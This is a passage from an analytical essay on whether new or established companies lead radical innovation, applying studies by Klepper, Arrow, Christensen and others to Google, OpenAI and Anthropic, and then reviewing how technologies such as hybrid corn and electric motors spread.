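The results depend partly on definitions. Golder and Tellis treat 3M as the pioneer in copiers and Xerox as a company that entered nine years later, when about 30 manufacturers were already competing. But Xerox's machine was the first automatic copier to use ordinary paper, so it would be the pioneer in a narrower category. Golder and Tellis defended their broad categories by pointing out that every leader could count as a pioneer if categories were narrow enough. A critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought the 47% failure rate was too high, because many start-ups disappear when their owners sell them at a profit.

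The choice of products is unlikely to explain why the pioneers did so badly. Golder and Tellis took 12 categories from a list of brands that led in 1923, most of which still led 60 years later. They chose another seven because each had a famous pioneer, but only two of those seven pioneers were still in the lead.

### Who introduces radical products

A pioneer can be a start-up or an old company, so these figures don't show which kind is more inventive. To find out, Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, listed 93 important innovations in household and office products since 1850 and found complete information on 64. Three experts scored each one for how different its technology was and how much more it offered customers. Fifty-three scored highly enough on both to count as radical. Chandy and Tellis called a company established if it was already selling the previous generation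 of product.

Established companies introduced 25 of the 53 radical innovations in the sample (47%). Their share rose from 8 of 30 (27%) before the Second World War to 17 of 23 (74%) after it. The shift is large, but the sample is small and includes only products that were selling more than a million units a year in 1994. It also leaves out drugs, weapons and factory equipment.

Company size also mattered. Small and medium-sized entrants introduced 42% of the radical innovations, large established companies 30%, and large entrants 11%. Companies with at least 2,500 employees never made up more than about 0.2% of American manufacturers, so large companies introduced a disproportionate share of the innovations. *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, claims that established companies produce most radical innovations.

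Chandy and Tellis suggested two reasons for the change. Newer technologies may need more money and expertise than a small company has, and many large companies had split themselves into divisions that could act independently. The Japanese watchmaker Seiko had two divisions that designed watches separately and competed to have their designs chosen. One result was the first quartz watch, which went on sale in 1969, when Seiko already had a large business in mechanical watches. A leading Swiss maker of mechanical watches waited until quartz watches had been on sale for years before adopting the technology.

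### Old companies in new industries

A company may enter a new market with experience from a related one. Klepper and Simons (2000), in *Dominance by birthright*, collected data on every American company that had made radios or entered television manufacturing. The few companies that came to dominate the television industry had all made radios first. More experienced radio makers were also more likely to start making televisions.

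The car industry had far more entrants. Klepper's *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (2009) traced the origins of the 714 American companies that began making cars between 1895 and 1925. Of these, 224 came from other industries, 142 were spinoffs from existing carmakers and 348 were other start-ups. In any given year, a company from another industry was 37% less likely to leave the car business than one of these other start-ups. The risk was another 30% lower for makers of carriages, bicycles or engines.

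These differences add up over several years. If start-ups had a 20% chance of closing each year, about 33% would last five years. By Klepper's estimates, about 51% of companies from other industries would last that long, as would about 63% of those that had made carriages, bicycles or engines. Most of them still disappeared eventually, as the industry shrank from 272 manufacturers in 1909 to nine in 1941.

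### Spinoffs

Spinoffs are new companies, but their founders already know the industry. In the Detroit area, they made up 48% of the companies that entered the car business, compared with 15% elsewhere. Olds Motor Works, which had made engines before it made cars, produced more spinoffs than any other carmaker except General Motors, and three of Olds's spinoffs became industry leaders. Nearly all the later Detroit-area entrants that became leaders were also spinoffs.

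Klepper found a similar pattern in semiconductors. Among the 92 larger American chipmakers whose origins he could trace, 53 of the 56 in Silicon Valley were spinoffs, compared with only 15 of the 36 elsewhere. Five of the ten largest semiconductor companies in 1975 were in Silicon Valley: Fairchild, three of its spinoffs, and a company descended from another Fairchild spinoff.

In both industries, leading companies produced more spinoffs than weaker ones. In the car industry, the spinoffs of leading companies also tended to last longer, especially if they started with a lot of capital. The nine that started with the most were 87% less likely to leave the business in any given year than most other spinoffs.

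This pattern makes it harder for one company to keep key knowledge to itself, because the company with the most valuable know-how also produces the most new competitors. But leading companies may also attract talented people who would have done well anywhere, and investors may be more willing to back founders from a famous company. The survival figures can't separate these advantages from the knowledge the founders brought with them.

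*Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit* (Klepper, 2007) develops a theory that disagreements lead employees to leave and start spinoffs. If managers reject a promising idea, the employee who proposed it may have to leave to pursue it. Klepper's later paper found that carmakers were more likely to produce spinoffs around the time another company bought them. This fits the theory, since new owners often change a company's plans.

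*Scaling Production*, a more recent study of Detroit, questions Klepper's explanation and notes that it rests mainly on how long companies survived. Survival is an imperfect measure of leadership because a small carmaker could last for decades without being important.

The law may have helped spinoffs in both places, since Michigan, like California, once banned non-compete agreements. Michigan's ban began in 1905, when Detroit was already growing quickly, so it can't explain how the city's car industry started. But it later made leaving easier for experienced engineers and managers.

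### What an established company has to lose

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why a monopolist might have less reason than an outsider to innovate, which economists call the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist makes a profit of 60 a year from its existing product and could make 100 from a better one that replaces it. The monopolist would gain only 40, because it would lose the 60 it already makes. An outsider, with no existing profit to lose, would gain the full 100. If developing the product cost the equivalent of 50 a year, the outsider would go ahead and the monopolist wouldn't.

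Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the monopolist may not keep earning 60 if it does nothing, because a competitor may introduce the new product. Suppose the innovation is less dramatic, so the old product would still sell. The monopolist would earn 80 if it controlled both products but 25 if an outsider got the new one first. It therefore gains 55 (80 − 25) by acting first, while the outsider would gain only 40. If both were bidding for the same patent, the monopolist would win.

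This works because competition lowers prices, so the two companies together would earn 65, less than the 80 that one company could earn alone. More generally, the monopolist will outbid the outsider if

monopoly profit > monopolist's profit under competition + outsider's profit under competition.

Without the threat of competition, the monopolist in this example would gain only 20 by raising its profit from 60 to 80. The threat adds the other 35. The monopolist might even buy the patent and never use it, just to stop anyone else from using it.

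Gilbert and Newbery assumed that a company could be sure of getting the innovation by paying enough. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that an outsider may try harder if nobody knows when research will succeed. In the earlier example, the new product is worth 100 and makes the old one worthless. If each company can pay for an extra one-in-ten chance of being first this year, that chance is worth 10 to the outsider, which would otherwise earn nothing. The monopolist keeps its 60 in any year when nobody succeeds, so if the outsider has an even chance of succeeding, the monopolist can expect to earn 30 without the extra chance. Being first would therefore gain it 70, which makes the extra chance worth only 7.

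In this example, the two companies have equally strong reasons to invest only if the monopolist is certain to lose its old business anyway. The less certain that loss is, the more the monopolist gains by waiting. For smaller improvements, the threat of competition may still make the monopolist invest more.

Managers' expectations therefore matter as much as actual profits. In a later working paper, Chandy and colleagues concluded that people trying to change a dominant company should stress that its existing technology will become obsolete, instead of presenting the new technology as an improvement. They also warned smaller companies not to boast that their products would make the old ones obsolete, because this may persuade a rich competitor to act.

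In all three economic arguments, the outsider can take the lead simply because it has less to lose. It doesn't need better information, since both companies know that the innovation is possible and what it would be worth.

### Skills and the arrangement of parts

Some management researchers think established companies fall behind because they can't do what a new technology requires. In a 1986 study of cement, airlines and small computers, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson found that established companies usually introduced the innovations that built on their existing skills, while new companies usually introduced those that made existing skills obsolete. In cement, for example, the rotary kiln required different know-how from the older vertical kilns, but later, larger rotary kilns built on what their operators had already learned.

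The radio makers fit this theory well, because making early televisions took many of the same parts and skills as making radios. Klepper's results on chips fit it too. Companies that had made transistors were more likely to start making integrated circuits than those that had made simpler components. But Chandy and Tellis pointed out that Tushman and Anderson had chosen their industries for convenience, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

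In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described how an established company can understand every part of a new product and still misjudge it. This can happen when the product has almost the same parts as the old one but fits them together differently, because the company's departments and habits of communication follow the old design. For example, separate teams working on the lens and the frame may be slow to notice a new problem that depends on both.

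Henderson and Clark studied machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon. Kasper Instruments led the market for machines that pressed the pattern directly against the silicon. Canon then sold one that kept a small gap between the pattern and the silicon, which caused less damage. Kasper had tried this too, but had not redesigned the rest of the machine to control the gap precisely enough. Its engineers examined Canon's machine and concluded that it was merely a copy of their own.

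This explanation is the closest of these to Yudkowsky's argument about secrets. Kasper could inspect everything that mattered and still failed to see its value. But its engineers were experts on the previous design, so according to Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity, they should have been among the first to understand the new one. Experience with a similar product may help a company recognise improvements to individual parts while making it overlook changes in how the parts work together.

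### Customers who don't want the new product

Clayton Christensen, a management professor, thought companies could also lose by listening to their customers. His best-known book, *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), relies heavily on the example of computer disk drives, which shrank from 14 inches across to 8, then 5.25 and 3.5. Each smaller drive held less data at first, so the main customers for the previous size didn't want it. New companies sold the small drives to makers of smaller computers, improved the drives and eventually took customers from the established companies. Christensen called this kind of innovation disruptive.

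Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, had working 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985. Its customers, who made desktop computers, showed little interest, and Seagate put off selling the smaller drives because it expected too little profit from them. Some former Seagate employees joined a new company, Conner Peripherals, which sold 3.5-inch drives for portable computers and grew very quickly. Conner was partly a spinoff, so its success also fits Klepper's idea that people leave when their employer won't pursue an opportunity.

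Critics have questioned how well Christensen's cases support his theory. The historian Jill Lepore pointed out in 2014 that Seagate was the largest disk-drive company in the year his book came out, having bought Conner the year before. In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of the examples in Christensen's books. The experts judged that only seven fitted all four main parts of his theory, including the claims that the established company could have responded and that it declined because it failed to. Christensen may still have been right about why Seagate was late, but the delay did not stop Seagate from leading the industry.

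In 2017 the economist Mitsuru Igami tested the economic explanations on the same industry. He used data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to build a model in which each company decides when to adopt the 3.5-inch drive. He used it to estimate what established companies would have done if they had ignored the effect on their older drives' sales. Concern about those sales accounted for more than half of the difference in innovation between established and new companies.

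Igami also found that established companies had a strong reason to act before competitors did, as Gilbert and Newbery had argued, and that they could develop the new drives more cheaply than newcomers. But the replacement effect outweighed these advantages. His model assumes that companies looked ahead and chose whatever would earn the most, so it can't rule out Christensen's view that managers misjudged the market.

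### Where the explanations conflict

| Explanation | When a new company should lead | When an established company should lead |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement (Arrow) | The new product would mostly replace a monopolist's existing sales | The new product would mostly add to its sales |
| Acting first (Gilbert and Newbery) | The established company can't secure the innovation in time | It can, and competition would reduce total profit |
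| Uncertain research (Reinganum) | The innovation makes the old product worthless, but nobody knows when it will arrive | The innovation is a smaller improvement |
| Skills (Tushman and Anderson) | The technology requires different skills | It builds on existing skills |
| Arrangement of parts (Henderson and Clark) | Familiar parts fit together in a new way | The parts improve but the design stays the same |
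| Customers (Christensen) | The first buyers are people the established company doesn't serve | Its existing customers want the product |

Arrow and Christensen both expect established companies to hesitate over a new product. Arrow thinks a monopolist hesitates because its customers would switch from the old product to the new one, whereas Christensen thinks an established company hesitates because its customers wouldn't switch. Both reasons can apply to the same product at different times, as may have happened with disk drives. If Christensen is right, an established company could solve the problem by giving a separate division its own customers. This would help much less with Arrow's replacement effect, because the parent company would still lose sales of the old product. It would have to let the division ignore those losses, as Seiko apparently did.

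The theories about skills and customers predict different outcomes when a new product is easy for an established company to make but unattractive to its customers. The 3.5-inch drive was such a product. New companies moved first, although Tushman and Anderson's theory would suggest that established companies should have led, since Igami found that they had lower costs.

The case of television doesn't help much to decide between the theories, because nearly every theory in the table predicts that radio makers would do well. They had the right skills and could sell televisions through the same shops to the same customers, and many households that bought a television kept their radio.

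Some of the theories are also easier to apply after the outcome is known. Nobody can directly measure whether a technology makes a company's skills obsolete, and researchers who know the company failed may be more likely to conclude that its skills were obsolete. Forecasters have to make that judgement before they know which companies will adapt. Seiko and its Swiss competitor both had to learn electronics, so a theory based only on the skills needed to make a quartz watch would have led to the same prediction for both.

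## New and established companies in AI

Two new companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have set nearly all the records for language models since late 2024, although most theories that favour established companies would have predicted that Google would dominate modern AI. Google had the money, chips, data and many of the best researchers, and its staff invented the transformer.

### Who has led since 2012

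In the 2010s, newcomers had many of the ideas in AI, but Google, an established company, led because it could buy the newcomers' companies. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, and formed a small company. Google bought it the next year for about $44 million in an auction that also drew bids from Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, a London start-up founded in 2010 by Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, for a price that press reports put between $400 million and $650 million. DeepMind then built AlphaGo and AlphaFold with Google's money and computers. Facebook, now called Meta, had also tried to buy DeepMind, and opened its own AI laboratory in December 2013.

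OpenAI's founders wanted to stop Google from keeping this lead. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that if people were bound to develop AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. (The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.) That December they and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three inventors, left Google to join.

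By 2019 OpenAI needed more computing power than donations could buy, so it set up a for-profit arm, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, Microsoft became the only supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses, and OpenAI could run its models only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's investment eventually passed $13 billion. OpenAI took the lead in language models with GPT-3 in 2020.

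Anthropic is a spinoff of OpenAI, founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice-president of research. He later said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive and that it was better to pursue one's own. Anthropic's origin fits Klepper's theory that disagreements produce spinoffs and his finding that leading companies produce the most. Amazon and Google became large investors in Anthropic in 2023.

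DeepSeek started the same year with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund co-founded by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips for its own AI work before the United States restricted exports in October 2022. DeepSeek therefore resembles the carmakers that came from other industries with money and related skills, although it has followed the leaders closely without overtaking them.

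### Why Google did not sell a chatbot first

Google had a chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, which was trained on public social media conversations. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Google researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas repeatedly asked to let outsiders use their chatbot, and that managers refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. Google announced LaMDA, a successor to Meena, in May 2021, but let only small groups of the public try it, starting in the summer of 2022.

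Weak technology was probably not the main reason. In April 2022 Google published results for PaLM, a language model that scored higher than GPT-3 on most of the tests given to both.

The people involved mostly say that Google was afraid of embarrassing itself. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google had more reputation at risk than a start-up and had to move more cautiously. Shazeer said that large companies faced too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in 2025 that people would not have accepted the chatbot from Google because it still had too many problems. In December 2025, Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said the company had invested too little after the transformer paper and had been too scared to release chatbots because they said foolish things.

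These accounts may leave something out, since caution is a more flattering explanation than a wish to protect advertising. Search advertising brought in about $162 billion in 2022, more than half of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A chatbot gives one answer instead of a page of links and advertisements. It also costs more to run, and Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with one probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. That month Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that profit margins on search would keep falling. He could welcome this because Microsoft had only a small share of the search business. Microsoft is a long-established company, but in search it was close to the outsider in Arrow's argument, with little to lose.

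Christensen's theory about customers also fits fairly well. Google's paying customers were advertisers, and early chatbots gave them nowhere to advertise. OpenAI sold subscriptions instead. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that OpenAI put advertisements in ChatGPT only in February 2026 and that Altman had once called advertising an undesirable last resort. The theory about skills fits poorly, since no company was better at building transformers than Google in 2020.

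Google's timing fits the economic arguments too. Before ChatGPT, nobody knew when a chatbot would threaten search, so Google could keep earning while it waited, as Reinganum's model would predict. Once ChatGPT made the threat obvious, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks. The risk to Google's reputation was real, since Bard made a factual error about a telescope in its first advertisement and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The threat to its advertising was less immediate, and search revenue kept growing, reaching about $198 billion in 2024.

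Brin's account gives some support to Yudkowsky's argument about secrets, because Google undervalued a method its own staff had invented. But OpenAI's competitors also knew about the method, and OpenAI got ahead because it was more willing to spend money on it and to let the public see a product that made mistakes.

### How far Google recovered

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Chandy and Tellis would have suggested roughly the opposite, since they thought independent divisions helped large companies innovate.

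OpenAI and Anthropic set every record on Epoch AI's index from September 2024 to September 2026 except two, which Google set with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, about two points above OpenAI's o1, which is about seven weeks of progress at the index's usual rate of 14 points a year. The estimates are uncertain enough that Gemini 2.5 Pro may not have been better than o1. OpenAI's o3 beat it 16 days later with 147.1.

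A list of records leaves out any company that always trails the leader by a few weeks, even though customers might hardly notice the difference. Google has recovered from an embarrassing delay and is now near the front, but it has not held the lead for long. Meta, which also has plenty of money and computing power, has set no records on this list.

Google's position looks stronger outside the rankings. Its cloud business had revenue of $30.7 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), although this includes subscriptions to Google's office software. Demand for its AI chips is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce the chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in that quarter, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's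 shipments. Anthropic is one of the main users of Google's chips.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Source of the figures | Press reports | Stock-market filing |

Anthropic published its figures in a filing before it sold shares to the public in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Companies are legally responsible for what they put in such a filing, but quarterly results are normally unaudited. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker because The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* takes its revenue figure from one unnamed person, and OpenAI declined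 to comment.

The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Anthropic's fees to its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. If it had subtracted the same proportion in the third quarter, its revenue would have been about $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's.

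This lead is recent. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, Anthropic's revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined was only $5.0 billion. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, but said the lead could be brief because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same rate as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was almost 20% below its projections.

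### Whether newcomers have really won

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on established companies for much of their money and most of their computing power, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the two companies' success is a victory for newcomers.

One reason to say yes is that the newcomers control the models and the know-how. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. Amazon and Google own 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic after the share sale, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* notes that their shares carry no votes. Amazon also has no observer on the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from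 about 27% in October 2025 to 24% in September 2026, and OpenAI may now use other cloud providers.

Anthropic has also avoided depending on a single supplier. It has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over several years, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX. If one of them became difficult to work with, the others would have a reason to take its place, although Anthropic admits that moving its work would be costly and time-consuming.

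Ford began in a similar way. The Dodge brothers made the engines and other main parts of its early cars, owned a tenth of its shares, and later sold cars of their own. Even so, historians treat Ford's success as that of a new company.

Where the money goes makes the opposite answer more convincing. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft received $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in a quarter when OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion. That sum includes a share of OpenAI's revenue and payments for cloud computing. OpenAI could pay it only because investors were covering its losses. In the same quarter, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion, more than half of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure.

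Established companies have also made large gains as shareholders. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic stake in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the same period. Amazon's gain was mostly on paper and could shrink if Anthropic's share price fell.

Established companies also control much of the access to customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three companies' cloud services, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud company bills the customer and keeps a fee. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could favour their own models. It must also pay for reserved computing capacity even if it doesn't use it, and all its commitments total about $895 billion.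 On this view, Anthropic is more like Genentech, which left the insulin market to Eli Lilly.

Teece's account of complementary assets would predict much of this. But who holds the key knowledge depends more on control of the models and know-how than on profit, and by that standard OpenAI and Anthropic are newcomers that overtook established companies. They are less independent than this suggests. Google owns shares in Anthropic, so it also gains if Anthropic beats Gemini, an arrangement close to Hanson's proposal that competitors buy shares in one another.

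### Why new leaders may share less

New companies led in AI partly because others shared their ideas. OpenAI built its language models on Google's published transformer, Anthropic's founders had learned to build such models at OpenAI, and DeepSeek could read papers that others had published. If Google had kept the transformer secret in 2017, competitors might not have been able to sell a chatbot before Google did, even if Google had been slow to sell one.

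A newcomer that takes the lead has less reason to keep sharing. OpenAI encouraged publication when it was trying to catch Google, but had become secretive by the time of GPT-4. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers move faster.

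The next start-up may therefore have less published research to draw on than OpenAI had, and it will need far more money to compete. It could still hire people from the leading companies, if enough of their employees know the important methods and are free to leave. An established company can also share an idea that newcomers use to overtake it, as AT&T did with the transistor. A newcomer can lead while sharing almost nothing, as the Wrights did until 1908.

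## How new technologies spread among users and countries

Competing producers have often copied a new technology within a few years, but potential users have often taken decades to adopt it. This matters because Christiano expects AI to be widely used before anyone could dominate the world with it. If adoption is slow, either the power to dominate will come late, or someone could have it while most people are still using something much weaker.

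### Hybrid corn

American farmers began planting hybrid corn commercially in the early 1930s. Breeders produced the seed by crossing different lines, and it yielded more than ordinary corn. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, compared how quickly it spread in different states and districts by fitting a logistic curve to each:

share of land planted with hybrids = *K* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*)).

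Here *t* is time, *K* is the ceiling, *b* sets how steep the curve is and *a* sets when it starts. The curve is S-shaped. Growth is slow at first, fastest about halfway up, and slow again near the ceiling.

Parts of Iowa had hybrid corn on 10% of their corn land by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach that share until after 1948. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, warned against blaming southern farmers for the delay. A hybrid suits a particular climate and growing season, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area, and good ones reached the South only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the areas where they could sell the most seed.

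Once farmers could buy good hybrid corn seed, how fast they switched depended largely on profit. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn nearly everywhere. A 15% gain is 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50 bushels, but only 3 on land that yields 20. Iowa, where yields were high, switched fastest. Profit also helped to explain why adoption leveled off at different shares. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, but in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota the share had settled at about 30 to 60%, because the seed didn't pay on poorer land.

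### Early and late adopters

Sociologists studied the same farmers to learn who adopted first. Everett Rogers drew on this work in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He called the first 2.5% of people to adopt something innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the 34% after them the late majority, and the last 16% laggards. Rogers set these percentages by assuming that adoption dates follow a bell curve and dividing the curve at fixed distances from the average.

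Everett Rogers's explanation of why some people adopt a technology before others is more informative than the S-curve of total adoption, which follows from adding up a bell curve of adoption dates. In his account, innovators tend to have money to spare and to tolerate risk. Early adopters are often people whose neighbours respect them, so others copy them. The late majority waits until most people they know have switched.

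An S-curve can also appear when nobody copies anybody. Suppose the price of a new seed falls steadily, and farmers differ in how much they would gain from it, with most near the average. Few farmers buy at the highest price, many buy as the price passes the average gain, and a few buy only when the price is very low. The shape of the curve therefore can't show whether people were copying their neighbours or waiting for a lower price.

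Griliches thought that personality and education might determine which farmers adopted hybrid corn first, but that these differences mostly cancelled out across whole regions. He admitted that poor land and poor people were usually found together, which made it hard to tell which of the two slowed adoption. The western edge of the Corn Belt helped separate them, because farmers there adopted slowly without being especially poor.

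### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, put both kinds of buyer into one equation. If *F* is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, then

rate of adoption = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*).

The last bracket is the share of people who haven't bought yet. Each year, a fraction *p* of them buy regardless of what others do, and a further fraction *qF* buy because others have. When *F* is small, there are few people to imitate, and when it is close to 1, few are left to persuade.

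Across many past products, *p* averages about 0.03 and *q* about 0.38. With these values, new adoptions peak after ln(*q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*) years, or about 6.2 years.

| Years after launch | Share who have adopted | Rate of adoption per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 15% | 7.4% |
| 6.2 | 46% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 81% | 6.3% |
| 15 | 97% | 1.1% |

Bass tested the model on past sales of eleven household products, and it predicted the size and date of the sales peak well. Predicting sales of a new product is harder because, until growth starts to slow, curves with very different ceilings fit the same early figures. Forecasters can borrow values from earlier products. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 uses of such models partly for this purpose. But forecasters would still have to decide which earlier products AI resembles,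 which is most of what people disagree about.

### Differences between countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a later study of 31 technologies in 139 countries, found an average lag of 41 years and that developing countries used the technologies only about half as intensively as advanced ones.

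The 45-year lag starts at the invention, so part of it is the time inventors took to turn a crude or expensive technology into one that most countries would want.

The S-curve also fits less well when researchers measure how much people use a technology. A country with one telephone exchange and a country with a telephone in every home have both adopted the telephone. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito concluded in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve when the data include intensity of use. They also found that the gap between countries in their use of a typical technology had narrowed by about 4% a year. At that rate, the gap halves in about 17 years. It narrowed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

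### Why electric motors took decades to pay off

In his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David asked why computers had raised productivity so little, and looked for an answer in the history of electricity. Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

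In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners who first switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved a little fuel. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and many owners had old ones that still worked. American manufacturing productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to these motors.

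Cheaper electricity and the economic boom of the 1920s also helped, so nobody can be sure how much of the delay came from learning to redesign factories. Still, the history is a good reason not to dismiss a technology for lacking early results.

### Ding on national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain a lasting economic lead by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries. The usual competing view is that the lead goes to the country that dominates the newest, fastest-growing industries. In the late 19th century, Germany was ahead in chemicals and American scientists were not yet the world's best. But the American economy pulled ahead because the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories.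 A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

If Ding is right about AI, the country that invents the best model could fall behind one that uses slightly worse models more widely. He thinks China is weaker at spreading technology than one would expect from its research.

Ding's theory rests on three industrial revolutions, which is a small sample, and it is easier to pick the decisive technology in each with hindsight. The United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials, which would have helped it whatever its engineers did. Ding's theory explains economic leads that built up over decades, whereas the American lead in atomic weapons lasted about four years and did not depend on how widely industry used nuclear power.

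### The case that AI will spread slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies the history of electricity to AI. Their category of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because each step after a method is invented can only happen so fast.

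In slides on the same argument, Narayanan gives an example of each step. A language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses one is an innovation, meaning a product. Individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Adaptation comes last, when organisations, rules and habits change to suit the technology, as factories eventually did for electric motors. A better model directly speeds up only the first step. Hospitals, for example, will still want evidence that a product is safe before they let it make decisions.

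Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish trying AI from relying on it. One survey found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but the researchers estimated that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They compared this adoption with that of personal computers, which 20% of people had adopted three years after they went on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison doesn't show that AI is spreading faster, because a computer cost far more than a chatbot account.

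In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens calls some of these choices of measure "somewhat twisted". She also argues that a change can be slow or predictable and still differ in kind from earlier ones. This is fair, but it doesn't refute the forecast that the change will take decades. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, challenges that forecast more directly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that superhuman AI in the scenario emerges in relative isolation in a laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on repeated exchange between research and real-world use. If AI can advance without that exchange, slow adoption in hospitals and factories can't hold back its progress.

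### How far AI has spread

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have recently used AI. Fewer than 4% said yes in September 2023, when the question covered only the production of goods and services. The bureau later widened the question to include any business function. Over eight months in which the question stayed the same, the share rose from 18% to 22%, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026.

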